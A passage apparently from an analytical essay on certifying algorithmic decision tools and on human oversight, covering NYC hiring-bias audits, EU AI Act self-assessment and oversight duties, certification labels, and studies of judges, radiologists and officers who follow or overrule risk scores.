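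*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports. More than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did disclose unfavorable results. This looks so different from the earlier finding partly because one audit can contain many ratios. The larger problem was poor data. When auditors had too few real applicants, the law let them use test data instead, and some produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats people.

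In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, which can greatly affect the results. Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a racial group, and the race of another 100 was unknown. If all of those 100 belonged to the group, its true selection rate could be anything from 25% to 75%, depending on how many of them were selected. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, on this extreme assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

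Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they most often left out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this can exclude the people most vulnerable to bias. It also reports that the population figures in some audits suggest the data didn't come from New York. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that auditors can build the test data in several ways, which may give very different results. An auditor can therefore produce results that please a client without making anything up.

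The law also requires only a narrow audit, which can miss disparities that appear at one stage of hiring or in one kind of job but not in the total. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires. An audit of the kind New York requires would have found no significant disparity, but a study of each stage found five significant disparities. For example, the ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

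A regulator could catch some of these problems by checking the audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat. New York's didn't do this well. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

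The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained money, staff and a research division, and its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). New York's experience so far supports Schmidt and Blatt in one respect, since outside critics found and published the failures. But they took more than two years, during which an applicant who read a published audit could not tell whether it was a bad one.

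### Self-assessment in the EU and audits in Illinois

An overseer in the European Union may find that no outside body has examined a high-risk system. Article 43 of the AI Act treats biometric systems, such as face recognition, separately from the other sensitive uses on the Act's list. The provider of a biometric system may assess its own product if it has fully applied the official technical standards. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that otherwise the provider needs a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved by a member state. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

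For all the other listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and the courts, providers assess themselves. This procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documents to see whether the product meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the product as the documents describe. AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedures in those laws, which often involve an outside body.

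The Act originally divided the work this way, but the Digital Omnibus, the amendment of July 2026, changed Article 43. It also postponed the duties for the listed uses to December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

If the officer worked in the EU, then, her vendor could probably declare that its risk tool met the Act's requirements without showing it to anyone. The tool would carry the CE mark found on toys and kettles, and she might easily assume that an independent laboratory had tested it. The declaration has some value as evidence, because a provider that makes a false one risks a large fine. But it is still the vendor's word about its own product, and a cautious officer should trust it roughly as much as she trusts the vendor's word on other matters.

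In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and won't cover ordinary vendors of risk tools. The results from Gujarat suggest that the audits' value will depend heavily on who selects the auditors and whether anybody repeats their work.

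### Certificates for organisations

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, and accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 covers only the certifier. Neither standard requires anyone to measure how often the officer's tool is wrong.

Requirements for certifiers help guard against incompetence, so an officer should prefer an accredited certifier to an unknown one. Their effect on incentives is less certain. Duflo and colleagues list ISO 14001, the older standard for environmental management, among the schemes in which the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. Certification under 42001 normally works the same way. The auditors in Gujarat also had to meet formal requirements for competence and independence, but they still made up readings.

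In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI and announced that a voluntary certification would follow. The guidance covers hospitals' practices, including how they monitor their AI tools and report safety problems. Certification could reasonably reassure a doctor that someone in the hospital is watching for errors, but she would still need other evidence that a particular diagnostic tool is accurate for her patients.

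One good reason management certificates are popular is that no certifier can retest every version of a tool that may be updated every month, but a vendor with sound procedures will test the updates itself. These certificates are risky, however, because procedures are much easier to document than results. A certifier that finds a complete file of test reports knows that the vendor tests its tools, but would have to read the reports to find out whether the tools passed.

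### How people respond to labels

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels made people trust AI more and more willing to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees felt that a label could ease their worries about privacy but did less to ease worries about how well a system performed.

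The survey asked about imagined situations, so it couldn't show whether people's trust was deserved, but trust seals provide some real-life evidence. Edelman cites research which found that shopping sites with seals could charge more without losing customers. He also points out that a company can easily measure a seal's value by showing it to only some visitors, and that hundreds of companies renewed their TRUSTe seals every year. Customers apparently kept responding to the seal even as the sites carrying it got worse.

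The same is probably true of AI labels. If two tools carry the same label and an overseer can't see any difference between them, the label will raise her trust in both equally, even if one is excellent and the other is dangerous. She can tell them apart only if the label comes with information that differs, such as error rates or the number of cases tested. The greater effect of labels at high stakes therefore has a drawback, because people rely on labels most where a bad certifier can do the most harm.

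### Questions to put to a certificate

An officer can't audit the certifier, but she can ask for facts that a good certifier will have. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every fairness audit should disclose, and notes that none of them requires demographic data that the institution doesn't already hold. It gives cases in which a published rate pointed one way and a figure that the auditor had calculated but left out pointed the other. A refusal to disclose such figures is therefore hard to excuse on grounds of cost. These six questions would be a reasonable start:

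- *Who chose and paid the certifier?* The best answer is somebody other than the vendor. A county could copy Gujarat by collecting a fee from every vendor and assigning certifiers at random. If the vendor did choose, the officer should ask whether it went to other certifiers first. A biased tool has a 20% chance of passing the strict certifier's test, but a vendor that tries three such certifiers has a 49% chance of getting at least one certificate, if their errors are independent.
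- *What did the certifier test?* It may have examined the vendor's procedures, the tool's ratings, or the decisions that officers make with the tool. Evidence about decisions is the most useful and probably the rarest. If the certificate says "unbiased", the officer also needs to know which measure of bias the certifier used and what the figures were.
- *On whom?* The certificate should state how many people the certifier tested the tool on, where they lived, and which groups it left out or knew too little about. The officer should be wary of invented test cases unless the certifier can show that they resemble real defendants.
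- *Which version?* Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a hiring tool had changed between one year's audit and the next, because the reports gave no version number. The officer should compare the number on the certificate with the one on her screen, and ask what the vendor has changed since.
- *How many applicants fail?* One auditor in New York gave tools a "pass" against various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed one. A low failure rate can have an innocent explanation, such as weak vendors withdrawing before the end, so the certifier should report withdrawals as well. It should also say how many certificates it has revoked.
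- *What happens after an error?* A good certifier has a way for officers and defendants to report mistakes, investigates them, and suspends the certificate if they are serious. The officer should also read the terms and conditions. TRUSTe's prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and a certifier that won't let anyone rely on its word has given the officer a strong reason not to.

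## Whether overseers can tell when to depart from the advice

A certificate doesn't show which of the tool's ratings are wrong, and many laws and policies therefore rely on the officer to notice the errors. If her corrections add more mistakes than they remove, the county might do better to use the tool's ratings unchanged.

### What the law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate:

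- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must also separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for the police and border authorities.

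These duties are meant to make good oversight possible. A provider could meet most of them with clear instructions, a warning and an override button, and nobody has to show that people are usually right when they override the system. Article 14 also mentions the danger of relying on a system too much, but not of relying on it too little.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a stricter test. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer can do this only if she meets four conditions. She needs *causal power*, which she lacks if the stop button is broken or the office ignores her objections. She needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation to see when and how to step in. She needs *self-control*, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which someone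 watching a fleet of driverless cars may lose through boredom. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, which an officer lacks if she jails people to protect herself from criticism.

The officer has causal power, since she can release a defendant whom the tool rates high risk. Her epistemic access is much more doubtful, because she would have to know which ratings are wrong. This access matters for responsibility as well as accuracy. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility. If the officer could not recognise a mistaken rating, it would be unfair to blame her for following it, and the defendant would have no one who could properly answer for the mistake, even though the officer had the final say.

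*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. At the first level, a person takes over when the system fails, as a driver does when an autopilot switches off. At the second, she detects errors in individual outputs. At the third, she and the system together do better than either would alone, which requires her to overrule the bad outputs and accept the good ones. An officer who receives a plausible rating for every defendant gets no signal that the tool has failed, so the first level isn't much use to her.

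### Experiments on people and machines together

By 2022 there was a good deal of evidence that people find it hard to tell when to depart from a system's advice. Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight from around the world and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Sterz and colleagues also cite Green's concern that oversight may mainly make flawed systems look legitimate, and the proposal that institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before they depend on it.

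Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

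The result depended heavily on which partner was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One group of researchers had used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, and two of these show the pattern well:

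| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The bird-watchers could see when the AI had made a silly mistake, while people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for choosing between the AI's answer and their own. If this is right, oversight has a problem, because organizations buy a tool mainly when it does better than their staff, and those staff may then be poor judges of when to overrule it. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

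The results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or people doing online piecework, who may have had little reason to care about the answers. Two studies of professionals help address this problem.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw an AI's estimates of the probability of various diseases, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

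The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average. The estimates made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve their answers, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how the evidence was combined. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake is the double-counting that the officer risks with the letter. A radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow and then treats the AI's high estimate as separate confirmation may be counting the same shadow twice.

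Giving the AI too little weight would only have wasted some of its benefit, but double-counting can make a person less accurate with AI help than without it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its answer.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

The study closest to the officer's situation looked at bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises the data, which run from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

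In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) investigated whether these overrides made decisions more accurate. A lenient judge will see more defendants miss court or get rearrested because more of them are free, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

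Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved by tracking how results changed from the strictest judges to the most lenient.

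On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

These figures depend on the estimates for jailed defendants. If the researchers had assumed nothing about those people, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But they got similar results with several other estimation methods, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

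Most of these judges overruled the algorithm badly, and secrecy can't explain their mistakes. The algorithm was a points score, the report in front of the judges listed every factor it used, and they had taken a course on how it worked. Visible reasons may help overseers catch errors, but this result should worry those who want interpretable tools for that purpose.

The successful judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points.

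The two groups had similar political views and years of experience, though fewer of the successful judges had worked in law enforcement. The officer therefore can't assume from her seniority that she belongs to the successful group. Her letter about the job is the kind of private information that the successful judges used well and the others used badly.

Angelova and colleagues mention similar findings from other fields. Managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and many doctors who departed from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat did no better than if they had chosen at random when to depart. But in another study, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines about medicines, perhaps because they knew more.

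### Newer experiments with language models

All this evidence comes from older systems that gave a score or a label. Language models can answer questions and defend their conclusions, which might make their mistakes easier to find. A 2022 experiment was encouraging, because people who consulted a model answered questions better than either did alone.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether this advantage held in subjects where people were unlikely to know anything relevant that the model didn't. In two studies, neither consulting the model nor several other simple kinds of help improved people's overall accuracy. The experiments used only fairly simple procedures and questions with two possible answers, so better procedures might still work. Still, the result fits the earlier pattern, in which people added little to a system that knew more than they did.

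*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, as the agents wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they often failed to run the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. How often they found defects varied a good deal from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same, so asking them how sure they were would have given a supervisor almost no information about which tasks needed a second look.

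### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial published in January 2026 had a much better result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods (HealthDay, 2026).

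With AI support, screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard method. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the extra detections didn't come from raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which may be ones the screening had missed, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (roughly 93). This met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was no worse on this measure.

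This trial is stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, because the patients were real and the researchers followed them up. But it doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues. It compared people using AI with people working without it, and AI usually helps in that comparison. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's answers.

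The way the hospitals used the AI may also matter. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which decided whether one radiologist or two would read it, and directed their attention by marking suspicious areas. A radiologist can look at a marked area and see for herself whether there is a lump, but the officer has nothing comparable to look at when a screen shows "high risk".

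### Following too much and following too little

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting readily available evidence against it. In the strong form, the person is aware of the evidence and follows the system anyway. An officer who never opens the file shows the weak form, while one who reads it, sees the perfect attendance record and still jails the defendant because of the score may show the strong form.

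Their best-known example is a 1992 experiment with pilots in a flight simulator. An engine caught fire, and an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the other one. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so, although their instruments showed that it was the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In the Iraq War in 2003, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system followed its mistaken classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, even though they had already noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

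Weak automation bias is a form of negligence, at least if the overseer had time to look. The strong form, following a system despite contrary evidence, is harder to judge because it isn't always a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues object that it hands over too much trust and interferes with people's autonomy and their duty to use their own judgement when the stakes are high. But when the tool was right 90% of the time and the officer 80%, she had good reason to expect the defendant to miss court, even though her own reading of the file suggested otherwise. The pilots didn't have a good reason to follow the checklist, because their instruments were better evidence. We therefore need to know how much trust a system deserved before we call following it automation bias.

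People also make the opposite mistake of relying on a system too little. *Algorithm aversion* is people's tendency to reject a system's advice after seeing it err, even when the system is more accurate than they are. The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight, and most of the bail judges would have made better decisions if they had overruled the score less often.

The same overseers can follow advice they should reject and reject advice they should follow. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This may be because following official advice gives a judge some protection if the defendant commits a crime. So a county that only taught its officers to be more sceptical might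 prevent some blind deference but also cause more bad overrides.

Overseers can also lose the skill they need. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work, and that the AI now does that work for them. *Position* (2026) adds that oversight may fail suddenly once people's understanding falls below some critical level. They can still approve outputs and follow every procedure, but can no longer work out what has gone wrong in an unusual case.

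The mechanism is plausible, though how fast it works must depend on the job. It affects what a certificate is worth, because officers tested in the tool's first year learned to assess defendants without it, and their successors may never have. If the certificate assumes that officers will catch some of the tool's errors, the certifier needs to repeat that part of the test even if the tool hasn't changed.

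### The case for committing in advance

Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that overseers should sometimes give up their power to overrule the AI. The argument concerns metacognition, people's ability to monitor and control their own thinking. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes metacognition as a second layer of thought that runs alongside the first. An officer uses it when she decides whether a case is simple enough to settle alone. According to Himmelreich, people often mistake hard cases for easy ones and so ignore the AI's advice when they need it most.

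Himmelreich compares the remedy to that of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. Decision makers who know they misjudge difficulty should likewise commit in advance to following the AI. If they don't, Himmelreich argues, other people may make the commitment for them.

Suppose an officer handles 1,000 cases, 600 of them easy and 400 hard. She and the tool are each right in 95% of the easy cases, but in the hard ones the tool is right 80% of the time and she is right 55%. She follows the tool whenever a case seems hard to her. The first column of results shows how many cases she gets right. The second shows this number if 100 of the easy cases involve decisive evidence that only she has seen, such as a letter, and the tool is right in only half of those.

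| Officer's policy | Tool has the evidence | Tool lacks it in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 890 | 845 |
| Recognises every hard case | 890 | 890 |
| Recognises three-quarters of them | 865 | 865 |
| Recognises half of them | 840 | 840 |

In the first column, discretion can only do harm, and Himmelreich's advice is right. In the second, an officer who recognises half of the hard cases still does slightly better by always following the tool, but one who recognises three-quarters should keep her discretion. The argument therefore requires measuring both how badly officers misjudge difficulty and how often they have important information that the tool lacks.

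*Looks Fine to Me* supports the first part of Himmelreich's argument, since its participants were as confident about tasks they did badly as about tasks they did well. Agarwal and colleagues' results are less favourable. AI help improved the radiologists' answers when they were unsure and made them worse when they were confident, so their confidence partly indicated when they needed help. That doesn't refute the argument, because the confident radiologists were mixing the AI's estimate with their own, and Himmelreich would have them adopt the AI's estimate outright.

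Committing in advance is also reasonable only under some easily overlooked conditions. The officer must have good evidence that the tool is better than she is at this task, and the failures of past certifiers show that a certificate may not provide it. The domain must also be stable. After a change such as the introduction of text reminders, an officer with discretion might notice that the tool has become too harsh, while one who has promised to follow it will keep jailing people on its advice. Because she has given up that discretion, someone else must watch for such failures and have the power to end the commitment.

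When Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, he knew what the danger was and roughly how long it would last, and his sailors, with wax in their ears, could still see the rocks and steer. A county that requires its officers to follow a risk tool likewise needs someone who can see danger and respond to it. Odysseus also restrained himself for his own good, but when an officer binds herself to the tool, its mistakes harm the defendant, so she needs a justification that takes him into account.

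A commitment imposed on everyone would also lose the benefit of judges who do better than the algorithm. A county could let those judges keep their discretion, but it would first have to identify them. By the usual statistical standards, it would need nearly 200 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish a judge whose overrides are right 60% of the time from one whose overrides are right half the time. At five overrides a month, that would take more than three years, and longer if some of the overrides send people to jail, because the county can't observe what they would have done if released.

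In the EU, a strict commitment could also conflict with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to disregard a high-risk system's output "in any particular situation". An office could probably still have its officers follow the tool by default, as long as they were really able to depart from it.

### Building distrust into the institution

The legal scholar Johann Laux shares the doubts about overseers' competence and motives, but would respond by changing the institutions they work in. The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because it has elections, courts and a free press in case officials are incompetent or dishonest. Laux would apply the same distrust to the people who oversee AI.

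Laux separates overseers who influence a decision before it takes effect, as the officer does, from those who review it afterwards, and proposes six principles that could apply to both. In the officer's county, these might require an officer to give written reasons for her decision and to hold the overseeing role only for a fixed period. Important decisions would need more than one person. No single body would have all three jobs of choosing the tool, using it and investigating complaints about it. Defendants could challenge decisions in court, and the county would publish enough information for outsiders to see how the arrangement was working.

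This has a clear advantage over Himmelreich's remedy because it doesn't depend on knowing in advance that the tool is better, and it gives reviewers a chance to find out if the tool is worse. It also suits the second layer of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. An analyst who sees a year of results can tell that a tool has become too harsh on young defendants, which an officer who sees one case at a time can't.

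Some of these measures could have disappointing effects. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon after it. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny had made the judges more cautious about their careers without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. Group decisions have a similar weakness, because two officers who read the same misleading file can easily make the same mistake.

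Reviewers, like certifiers, also hear about mistaken releases but seldom about needless jailings, so their distrust may push officers towards jail.

### Designs that keep the overseer useful

The county could have the officer record her own prediction before she sees the tool's. This prevents the rating from influencing how she reads the file, and it keeps her in practice. The county also learns how much her disagreement with the tool should count. However, she may become attached to her first answer. Since people combine evidence badly, the county could calculate the combined probability from the two predictions instead of asking her to do it in her head.

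Another option is to let the system decide the cases it is confident about and leave the others to people. Sterz and colleagues describe a version for tasks with many possible answers, in which the system produces a short list that has a known probability of containing the right answer. If the list has only one entry, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On some tasks this has been more accurate than letting people choose freely.

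But the cases that a system leaves to people may be unrepresentative. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three methods of dividing cases on a set of chest X-rays in which one class was rare. When the methods passed on about a tenth of all the images, they passed on between 38% and 48% of the rare class. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People given a very lopsided mixture were less accurate on the more common kind than people given a balanced one. They may have begun to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. An officer who saw only the tool's difficult cases might similarly start releasing or jailing people to make her decisions look more balanced.

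Random samples avoid this problem. The county could pick one case in twenty at random, have an experienced officer decide it without the tool, and investigate when the officer and the tool disagree. Because the sample resembles the full caseload, it gives a fair picture of the tool's performance and provides practice on ordinary cases as well as strange ones. It does little for defendants outside the sample, except by leading to repairs that help later defendants.

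The county could also test the overseers. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* warns that oversight can become an illusion of control, and proposes stress tests with incentives. In a simple version, a supervisor would slip old cases with deliberately wrong ratings into a practice queue and reward officers who caught them. The supervisor would also have to penalise officers for overruling correct ratings, to discourage them from rejecting everything. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest having the software question users about their decisions or show them possible reasons to doubt the recommendation. This should help most with weak automation bias, where people don't check.

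Finally, the county could allow overrides only on listed grounds, such as Lange's conditions for withholding deference. This keeps most of the benefit of committing in advance. In the 1,000-case example, an officer who followed the tool except in the 100 cases where she had decisive new evidence would get 890 right, compared with 845 if she never overruled it. She would only have to check whether the tool had received a particular document, rather than judge how hard the case was.

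The choice of grounds for departing from the advice matters a great deal. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pre-trial officers could recommend departing from the algorithm in specific situations, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to detain someone whom the algorithm would have released. A list of grounds that included threats to the community but not new jobs would let the officer be harsher than the algorithm but not act on the defendant's letter.
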